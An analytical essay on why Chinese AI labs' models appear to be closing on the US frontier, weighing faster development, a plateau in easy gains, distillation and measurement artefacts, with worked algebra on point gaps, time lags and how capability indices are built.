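# Why Chinese AI models are closing on the US frontier: faster development or a plateau in easy gains

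## What the gap is and how people explain it

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest large language models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for users. The three leading US companies are OpenAI, which makes GPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Four of them matter most for the comparison with the US: DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund; Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University also called Zhipu; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and the technology group Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In 2025 and 2026, the best models from these companies came within months of the best US models on many measures. Researchers, investors and officials disagree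 about why, and some doubt that the gap has narrowed at all.

Labs train a model in two stages. In pretraining, a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Much of the second stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Both stages use compute, the computation that goes into training, testing or running models. US labs have far more of it than Chinese labs. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, combined.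 Given that difference, one would expect the Chinese labs to fall behind.

### Chinese against US, open against closed

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or programming interface. Open-weight models can carry licence restrictions that open-source models do not. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models on a blog, notes that the licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially.

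Writers often treat the gap between Chinese and US models as the same as the gap between open-weight and closed models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading US models are closed. There are important exceptions. Meta, a US company, made the strongest open-weight models of 2023 and much of 2024, the Llama series, and then began to move away from open release. Baidu kept its models closed until DeepSeek's success persuaded it to release open weights, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed models.

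Treating open models as Chinese models can distort a trend line. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But the open model that closed the gap in the first era was Meta's Llama 3.1, so only the two later eras are evidence of how quickly Chinese labs catch up.

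### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek started the current debate in January 2025 by releasing R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1-preview, only four months earlier. R1 was cheaper than its US counterparts and anyone could download it, and its success wiped about $1 trillion off US technology shares. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did much economically valuable work with R1, whereas the Chinese models of mid-2026 could handle many of the programming tasks that businesses were paying Anthropic for.

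ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the releases in between. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company Artificial Analysis produces the index by running a set of tests on each model and combining the results into one score. By mid-September, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed K3 down to ninth.

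Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, so Moonshot could build it in three months without pretraining a new model. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index on the day of its release, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

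That position did not last either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). By the end of the month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) were also testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile revised its index, adding harder tasks and more private tests. In early December, K3.1 Pro was in twelfth place and no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to an article by 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US large models ahead again?").

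### Three ways to state the distance

The point gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on the same day. On 23 October, it was three points on the Artificial Analysis index, with Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55. In early December, it was eighteen points, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47. A revision of the index had lowered K3.1 Pro's score by eight points, though the model itself had not got worse, so point gaps from two versions of a test do not belong in one series.

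The time lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present score. Labs release models weeks or months apart, so an earlier US model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. Analysts have to estimate the lag from the US models that scored just above and just below it, or fit a trend line to each country's releases and measure the time between the lines. Newspaper reports that China is some number of months behind usually refer to this lag.

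The forward lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, and it depends on assumptions about compute, talent and the pace of research. It can differ a good deal from the time lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's study of K3, calculates both on Epoch AI's capability index. K3 matched what US labs had released about five months earlier. But the Chinese trend line would reach the score of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic release of April 2026, only in March 2027, nearly eight months after K3. The forward lag is longer because the Chinese line on that index climbs more slowly than the US one.

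Estimates of the gap vary widely, even within a single summer. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the US led by six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). A month later Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the lead at "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who might be expected to claim the most progress, had said earlier in the year that the gap may be "actually widening".

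### Faster development

The faster-development explanation is that the gap is narrowing because Chinese labs are improving their models faster than before, or faster than US labs are. The best argument for it starts with US export controls, which keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese labs. A lab that cannot buy more computing power has to use what it has more efficiently.

Attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of a text to every other piece, needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst interviewed in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says Chinese labs found algorithms that cut the complexity of those calculations about tenfold, "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as US labs did at first. Moonshot claims more broadly that K3's new architecture delivers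 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

Openness may add to the speed, since one lab's published method becomes the next lab's starting point. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, connects the country's open approach with "faster iteration among Chinese labs". Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), adds that open release brings in outsiders to test and improve the models. In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, Alberto writes that "constraints breed creativity" and argues that K3 is good because of Moonshot's limits. In his view, labs with too few constraints lose focus, labs with too many stall, and the Chinese start-ups sit in between.

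All this explains how a lab with little compute can reach a given level of capability, but the gap narrows only if the savings keep coming and US labs are slow to adopt them. Epoch AI doubts both. Rich labs can read published methods as easily as poor ones and can afford more experiments, and most major inventions so far, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

### A plateau in easy gains

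According to the plateau explanation, the gap is narrowing because the easy gains are exhausted and the frontier is advancing more slowly. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. On this view, all labs use much the same recipe, and each further increase in data and compute costs more and yields less. The leader reaches these diminishing returns first. Followers still get larger gains from each increase, so they keep catching up, and no lab has a technique that the others cannot reproduce.

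In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an essay written soon after R1's release, Marcus calls the outcome "a kind of crowding at the top", with price wars to follow. He is blunter in *CONFIRMED*, writing that "everyone is landing in more or less the same place". In March 2024, he had made a prediction, which he later reprinted, that by the end of that year there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and no massive advance beyond it. After K3 came out, he presented the near-parity of US and Chinese labs in *China has all but caught up* as the "tie" he had forecast in January 2025.

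Marcus's record is mixed. Many other developers did reach GPT-4's level, and by Cloutier and colleagues' scores, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024. But Marcus also emphasized that there was still no GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 series and GPT-6. K3 also fell from third place to ninth in two months, which is hard to explain if the frontier has stopped advancing.

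A more defensible version of the plateau explanation applies it to one method at a time. Gains from a method run low, followers close in, and then a new method opens the gap again. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle like this, running from early scaling through reasoning models to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. However, they attribute the catching up to copying rather than exhausted gains.

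### Readings that need neither

Following may be easier than leading. A follower knows that something can be done and roughly how, so it can skip many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on. In November 2024, Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* sketched a pessimistic and deliberately extreme version of this view, in which Chinese labs would eventually match each Western advance, but the frontier would have moved by then, so they would always be about six months behind. This view explains a short, constant lag, but it can explain a shrinking one only if following has also become easier over time.

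Many in Washington think Chinese labs are catching up mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* raised both distillation and smuggled chips as soon as K3 appeared. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, a charge China's foreign ministry called "groundless". Epoch AI argues that a lab can catch up by copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs, but can overtake that rival only with improvements of its own.

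The tests may account for part of the narrowing. Of the 35 results that Moonshot published for K3, scaling01 counts 24 on vision and agent tasks and none on long texts, cybersecurity or biology. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares training aimed at tests to schools that teach pupils to pass exams, although she gives Moonshot's talent and resources much of the credit for K3. Scores also bunch together near a test's maximum even if the models' abilities still differ, which is known as a ceiling effect. scaling01 checked for this by mathematically stretching the top of the Artificial Analysis scale, and Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster bursts of progress than the US labs. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, showed no catch-up.

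The last possibility is that US labs have better models than the ones they release. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely reason K3 seemed to catch up, and says labs are holding models back because of legal uncertainty over dangerous skills such as hacking. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and their estimate for Mythos and Fable 5 is 114 days. A constant delay hides some of the US lead but cannot make it appear to shrink.

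### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and scaling01 suspects that most of them are, but they imply different outcomes. If easy gains are running out, labs in both countries should converge near a common level, and price will matter more than rank. If Chinese labs are developing faster, they could go on to take the lead. If they are mostly copying or distilling US models, they can come very close without passing them.

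Forecasters can reach different conclusions just by using different measures. When scaling01 extended the trend lines in July 2026, Chinese models were projected to overtake US models in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's index.

祁 also raises the possibility that the gap will grow. US labs now use their strongest models to help build the next ones, and they are trying to stop rivals from training on those models' outputs. If both efforts succeed, the US lead in capability will also let US labs do research faster than their rivals. 祁 concedes there is not yet enough evidence that this difference in research speed exists, but considers it more worth watching over the next two or three years than any single ranking.

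## What each explanation predicts

Faster development in China and a plateau in the US would both narrow the gap, so the narrowing alone does not show which is happening. The two explanations differ on whether Chinese labs have sped up or US labs have slowed down. Simple algebra shows what to measure, and why the point gap and the time lag can move differently for the same models.

### How the gap and the lag move

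Let F(t) and C(t) be the leader's and follower's scores at time t. The point gap, F(t) − C(t), changes at the rate F′(t) − C′(t), where F′ and C′ are the two speeds in points per year. The gap shrinks whenever the follower is gaining points faster than the leader.

The time lag L is the value that satisfies

F(t − L) = C(t)

The lag itself changes over time, so differentiating both sides gives F′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt) = C′(t), and therefore

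dL/dt = 1 − C′(t) / F′(t − L)

The lag shrinks when the follower's score is rising faster today than the leader's was when it passed the same score. If the two rates are equal, the lag stays constant. The leader's current rate is not in the formula, so a slowdown at the frontier does not directly affect the lag until the follower reaches the score at which the slowdown began.

The point gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed during the lag, so dividing the published gap by the published lag gives the leader's speed. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which in 2026 is close to comparing China with the US. On its capability index, the gap has averaged 8 points and the lag four months since January 2026, so the frontier was gaining about 24 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI comparison gave a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months,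 or about 28 points a year. Epoch gives lags in whole months, and an earlier lag of three and a half months would also work out to 24 points a year, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

### An illustration with three cases

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader gains 24 points a year and the follower is 12 points behind, a gap of six months at that rate.

In case A, the follower speeds up to 30 points a year while the leader stays at 24. By the formula, the lag shrinks by a quarter of a month every month. After a year, the gap is 6 points and the lag is three months.

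In case B, the leader slows to 12 points a year, and the follower reaches each of the leader's scores six months later. For the first half-year, the follower still gains 24 points a year, as the leader did before it slowed, so the gap falls to 6 points. The follower then reaches the score at which the leader slowed, and it slows to 12 points a year too. After a year, the gap is 6 points and the lag is still six months.

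In case C, the leader slows to 12 points a year while the follower continues at 24. The first six months are identical to case B. After that, the follower is gaining points twice as fast as the leader did over the same range, so the lag shrinks by one month every month. Both the gap and the lag reach zero at the end of the year.

| Case | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| A: follower speeds up | 9 points, 4.5 months | 6 points, 3 months |
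| B: leader slows, follower retraces its path | 6 points, 6 months | 6 points, 6 months |
| C: leader slows, follower keeps its speed | 6 points, 6 months | 0 points, 0 months |

The point gap after a year is not enough to tell case A from case B. It has halved in both, although the follower sped up in A and the leader slowed down in B. The lag distinguishes A from B, but it also shrinks in case C, where the follower's speed has not changed. Telling all three apart requires measuring each side's pace and comparing it with that side's own past pace.

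Exhausted gains alone do not explain case C. If improvements become hard to find above a certain level, they should become hard for every lab that reaches it, as in case B. In case C, however, the follower moves through the hard stretch at twice the leader's speed. That could happen if the leader's work made progress there easier for later labs, for example through published methods or distillation. A plateau alone therefore predicts a smaller point gap but an unchanged lag. It predicts parity only if the frontier stops advancing altogether, or if following is also easier than leading.

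### Why scores can converge while the lag grows

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) formalizes the plateau explanation by comparing a leader whose training spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. It measures loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly as compute increases. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both developers. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

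The leader's advantage in loss grows at first. With the paper's figures, it peaks a little over three years after the time when $1,000 was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. It then shrinks toward zero, because each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less.

In this model, the meek developer falls further behind in time even as the losses of its AI models become hard to tell apart from the leader's. The meek developer takes nearly two years to increase its effective compute as much as the leader does in one, so its lag grows by about half a year every year.

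The model has limits as a guide to China. Gundlach and colleagues assume that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms, and they measure how well AI models predict a fixed body of human text. They say they are uncertain whether the result holds for AI models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data generated by other models, which is a serious limitation because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Their data on real AI models, which used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, were inconclusive.

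In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that the convergence depends on the scale used. They prove that two developers' results on any score with a maximum always converge in the long run, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster, because both approach the same limit. On scores without a maximum, results generally converge only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

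Fogelson and colleagues' main example uses the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They took METR's trend and added a hypothetical developer that follows it more slowly. The gap between the two keeps growing when measured by time horizon, but it first grows and then shrinks when measured by the chance of completing a four-minute, one-hour or four-hour task. They warn that the gap between the US and China could likewise grow on one measure and shrink on a similar one.

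The time lag avoids this particular problem. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the date when the leader passed the follower's present score, as long as better models still get higher scores. In the formula, C′(t) and F′(t − L) are speeds at the same score, so a compressed scale reduces both in the same proportion. The point gap compares speeds at different scores, so compression near the top affects the leader more. The lag is still hard to measure because ceiling effects obscure when the leader passed a given score, and a different selection of tasks can change which model comes out ahead.

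Release dates also affect the lag. Between Chinese releases C′ is zero, so the lag grows by a month every month and then drops when the next model comes out. The lag is therefore lowest when measured just after a release. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts talk that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 estimated its lag on the Artificial Analysis index at about one and a half months by comparing it with the nearest US models, but nearly three months by comparing trend lines.

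### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that gets part of its progress from the leader. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a country that pauses AI development would stay ahead of one that carries on. In the simple version of the model, the follower's speed is

C′ = a + δ × (F − C)

Here a is the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by absorbing knowledge from the frontier. Gan calls this second part diffusion, and it could include published methods, stolen secrets and distillation.

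Now suppose the leader halts when the gap is G points. Own research removes a fixed number of points each month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. Solving the equation gives

gap after t months = (G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The gap reaches zero ln(1 + u)/δ months after the halt, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment.

The next step is to compare this catch-up time with the raw lead, meaning the number of months by which the leader was ahead before it stopped. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its speed was a + δG, and the raw lead was G/(a + δG) months. Dividing one by the other gives

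catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises as diffusion becomes more important, because a follower that relies on the leader's knowledge has less left to absorb as it gets closer.

Gan's central case is a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. At the moment of the halt, diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress. In the illustration, where the follower is 12 points behind and gains 2 points a month, about 1.6 of those points would come from the leader and 0.4 from the follower's own research. After the halt, the follower would cover roughly 8 of the 12 points in the first six months and need another six months for the remaining 4.

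Nobody has measured that 80%. Gan calculates it from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw US lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using algorithms discovered in the US. Gan's calculation converts this judgement about Chinese dependence into a percentage without testing it.

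The diffusion share is also sensitive to the inputs. If catching up takes twelve months, a four-month lead implies a u of 15.8 and a diffusion share of 94%, while an eight-month lead implies a u of 1.4 and a share of 58%. The assumption that diffusion is proportional to the gap is untested. In a fuller version of the model, where a lab's own research speeds up as its compute and capability grow, the share is 81%. The follower's own research in that version is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which could be compared with Chinese labs' actual resources.

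The model also covers a leader that slows without stopping. The gap then moves toward the level at which the two speeds match, which equals the leader's speed minus a, all divided by δ. Suppose again that the leader slows from 24 points a year to 12. The follower then has less to learn from, so it slows too, and the lag at first rises to a little over seven months. After a year, the gap is 6 points and the lag is six months, as in case B. Both keep falling and settle at about 4.5 points and 4.5 months. The follower catches up only if the leader's pace drops below that of the follower's own research, about 5 points a year in this example.

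When the leader slows, a dependent follower soon slows too, but a follower with strong research of its own can keep going, as in case C. A real pause by US labs would be the clearest test of which kind of follower the Chinese labs are.

### Slower progress and costlier progress

Progress can become more expensive without slowing down, so the rising costs often cited as evidence of a plateau don't prove one on their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out the standard economic model, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ideas take more effort. Technology can still improve at a constant rate if research effort keeps growing, and that rate is proportional to the growth rate of effort. In the paper's default example, the number of researchers rises by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%.

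AI training shows the same pattern. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a widely used scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about ninety times as much training compute. A lab whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year, like the leader in Gundlach and colleagues' model, achieves that in about twenty months. The next halving takes another ninety-fold increase and another twenty months, so the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace while the compute required grows exponentially.

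*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the economic model to AI, treating the compute labs use for experiments as research effort. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a constant rate. In this model, the time horizon keeps growing as long as compute does, even if better algorithms become harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

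OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, on this path, an AI model that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They checked one of their model's predictions on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found it broadly right, though they do not consider the evidence decisive.

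Their forecast also assumes that compute is the bottleneck in research, which rules out a large acceleration from AI systems doing the research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about such an acceleration. It also predicts that ideas in AI will become harder to find, but it estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If AI systems become capable researchers, labs could run so many of them that the growing difficulty might be only "a minor friction".

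When progress becomes more expensive, it favours whoever can pay for it. If US labs maintain their pace by increasing compute faster than Chinese labs can, China's lag should grow unless Chinese labs find savings or copy more. Evidence of rising costs therefore supports the plateau explanation only if the US pace has also fallen. Even then, slower growth in compute could be the cause, rather than a shortage of good ideas.

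### Observations that would separate the explanations

Distillation should narrow the gap unevenly, because some abilities are easier to copy than others. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will fall short in some areas, and rejects the popular forecast that all models will saturate and become alike. It lists how well distillation carries over to new applications among its uncertainties.

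scaling01 proposes a more specific test. US labs filter their models' answers about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is difficult for outsiders to train on them. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, their models should do worse on these subjects than their coding scores suggest. The test has a weakness, which is that a lab that concentrated its training on popular coding benchmarks would show the same pattern without distilling anything.

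A plateau in easy gains should let trailing US and European labs catch up too, whereas faster development in China should not help them. The choice of labs can mislead, though. scaling01 points out that Moonshot and Z.ai, whose scores have risen steeply, are the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, and that an analyst who looks only at them is looking only at labs that succeeded.

Each prediction in the table assumes that only one explanation applies. The plateau column also assumes that progress at the frontier slows but doesn't stop, and that following is no easier than leading. The last column covers weak or narrow tests, release dates and unreleased models.

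| Observation | Faster development | Plateau | Distillation | Measurement artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the US frontier | Steady or rising | Falls | Steady | Appears to fall on tests with a maximum score |
| Pace of Chinese labs | Rises | Steady, then falls at the level where US labs slowed | Rises as distillation spreads; falls after the US pace falls | Rises mainly on tests that labs can train for |
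| Point gap | Shrinks and may reverse | Shrinks | Shrinks, then settles above zero | Shrinks on tests with a maximum score; may grow on others |
| Time lag | Shrinks and may reverse | Unchanged | Shrinks, then settles above zero | Drops at each Chinese release, then grows again |
| Held-out tests | Same narrowing as on public tests | Same narrowing as on public tests | Narrowing varies by subject | Little or no narrowing |
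| Hacking and weapons-related subjects | Same narrowing as elsewhere | Same narrowing as elsewhere | Chinese models do worse than their coding scores suggest | Chinese models do worse if their developers trained for other tests |
| Other trailing labs | Remain behind | Catch up too | Catch up if they also distil | Catch up on the same public tests |
| US labs restrict access to their models | Little effect on Chinese progress | Little effect on Chinese progress | Chinese progress slows | Public gap shrinks if US labs withhold their best models |
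| A clear and lasting Chinese lead | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only on some tests |

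## Whether the gap has narrowed on capability indices

On Artificial Analysis's tests, the best Chinese models were about half as far behind the US frontier at release in late 2026 as in early 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, the lag grew in the second half of 2025 and may have shrunk again in 2026, with no steady trend. Both organisations test many of the same models, so the disagreement must come from which tests they choose, how they combine them, or how analysts measure the lag in months.

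### Averages, votes and item response theory

The simplest index is a weighted average. If a model scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and the tests have weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the version of the company's index in use since November 2026. The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Some tests produce ratings, which the company converts to percentages. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, a rating of 500 counts as 0% and 2,500 as 100%. The test makes up 15% of the index, so a rating of 1,500, or 50%, adds 7.5 points.

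The index's weights reflect a judgement about what matters. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, agent and coding tests made up 58% of the index. scaling01 objects to that emphasis and to an average that ignores how hard each test is, and thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. The company also changes its tests often, and went through nine versions of the index between January and November 2026.

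Arena, a public website, ranks models by votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then gives each model a rating, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Artificial Analysis scores models on professional tasks in a test called GDPval-AA. AI models judge the work, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1,668 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,760. Under the Elo formula, that gap means K3's work should win about 37% of comparisons with Fable 5's.

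Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so percentage gaps are hard to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the US lead over China at 2.7% in March 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, in a brief for business readers, quotes the same report as saying the gap has "effectively closed". If the 2.7% refers to ratings of around 1,500, the difference is about 40 points, and the US model would win 56% of votes. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the percentage to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes. Voters also tend to ask for things that both models do well, and a near-even vote on such requests is weak evidence about harder work. K3 beat every US model, including Fable 5, in Arena's contest for building web pages.

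Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies it to whole benchmarks. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is how sharply scores rise with ability around that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar strength well. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The models do not all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of them have taken more than one to link the tests.

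scaling01 illustrates this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on Anthropic's own version of the index. The fitted difficulty is slightly below 130, and the ability of Claude 3 Opus is a little lower still, so the model should score just under 50%. It scored 50.4%.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because its predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores have no maximum. Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI rescales each test so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions.

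A single ability score hides uneven skills, because a model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at mathematics scores somewhere in between. An eight-point ECI gap in 2023 is also the same size as an eight-point gap in 2026 only under the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

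### How a ceiling shrinks a gap

Under the same equation, a constant gap in ability can appear to close on a test. An example is a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, taken by two models whose abilities always differ by 1.

| Abilities | Scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 23 points |
| 1 and 2 | 73% and 88% | 15 points |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 7 points |
| 3 and 4 | 95% and 98% | 3 points |

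If both developers gain one unit of ability a year, the follower stays one year behind, but the score gap falls from 23 points to 3 in three years.

An analyst can undo the compression with the logit, which turns a score p back into an ability:

ability = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit transformation turns a score of 88% into about 2 and a score of 98% into about 4. This works well for one test, but for an average of several it can fail to correct for a ceiling that affects only some of them. Suppose an index averages an easy test of difficulty −3 and a hard one of difficulty 2, both with slope 1. Models with abilities 0 and 1 score 95% and 98% on the easy test, and 12% and 27% on the hard one. Their averages are 54% and 63%, well below the maximum, but the logits of those averages give an ability gap of about 0.4 when the true gap is 1.

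### The lag on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models using data from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score so far and found how long ago the US frontier was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, a US model from March 2023.

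Chinese models' scores stalled in the second half of 2025, which the average does not show. Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model scored 145.3 in July, about two points behind Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Over the next five months, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new flagships, which scored between 144.6 and 145.3. The US frontier rose from 147 to 154 in the same period, with GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the gap grew to almost nine points. By mid-December, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

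Chinese labs seem to have made up some of this ground in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first US model to score higher. scaling01 estimates that K3 was also about five months behind in July. The fall from eight months to five could be noise. Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, and the US frontier gained about 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026, so an error of three points would change the lag by about three months. The eight-month figure was also measured midway through a long wait between releases, while both five-month figures were measured on release days, when the lag is usually shortest.

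Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models use different rules, which matters when comparing their results. The October 2025 analysis covers the period since January 2023. Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones in time at each score level, then averaged the lags. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline gives it as three months. The gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

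For January to May 2026, Epoch AI averaged over days instead. It refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those fits. This generous rule gives a lag of four months, while requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score gives six. With a gap of 8 points, a four-month lag implies that the frontier gains 24 points a year. A six-month lag implies 16, which is closer to the 12 points it gained in the year to April 2026.

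Most of the apparent fall from China's seven-month lag up to 2025 to the open models' four-month lag in 2026 comes from using different rules. Under the stricter rule, which is closer to the one in the US–China comparison, the open models' lag is six months. The rise in their lag from three months to four is also weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier average includes the months in 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model.

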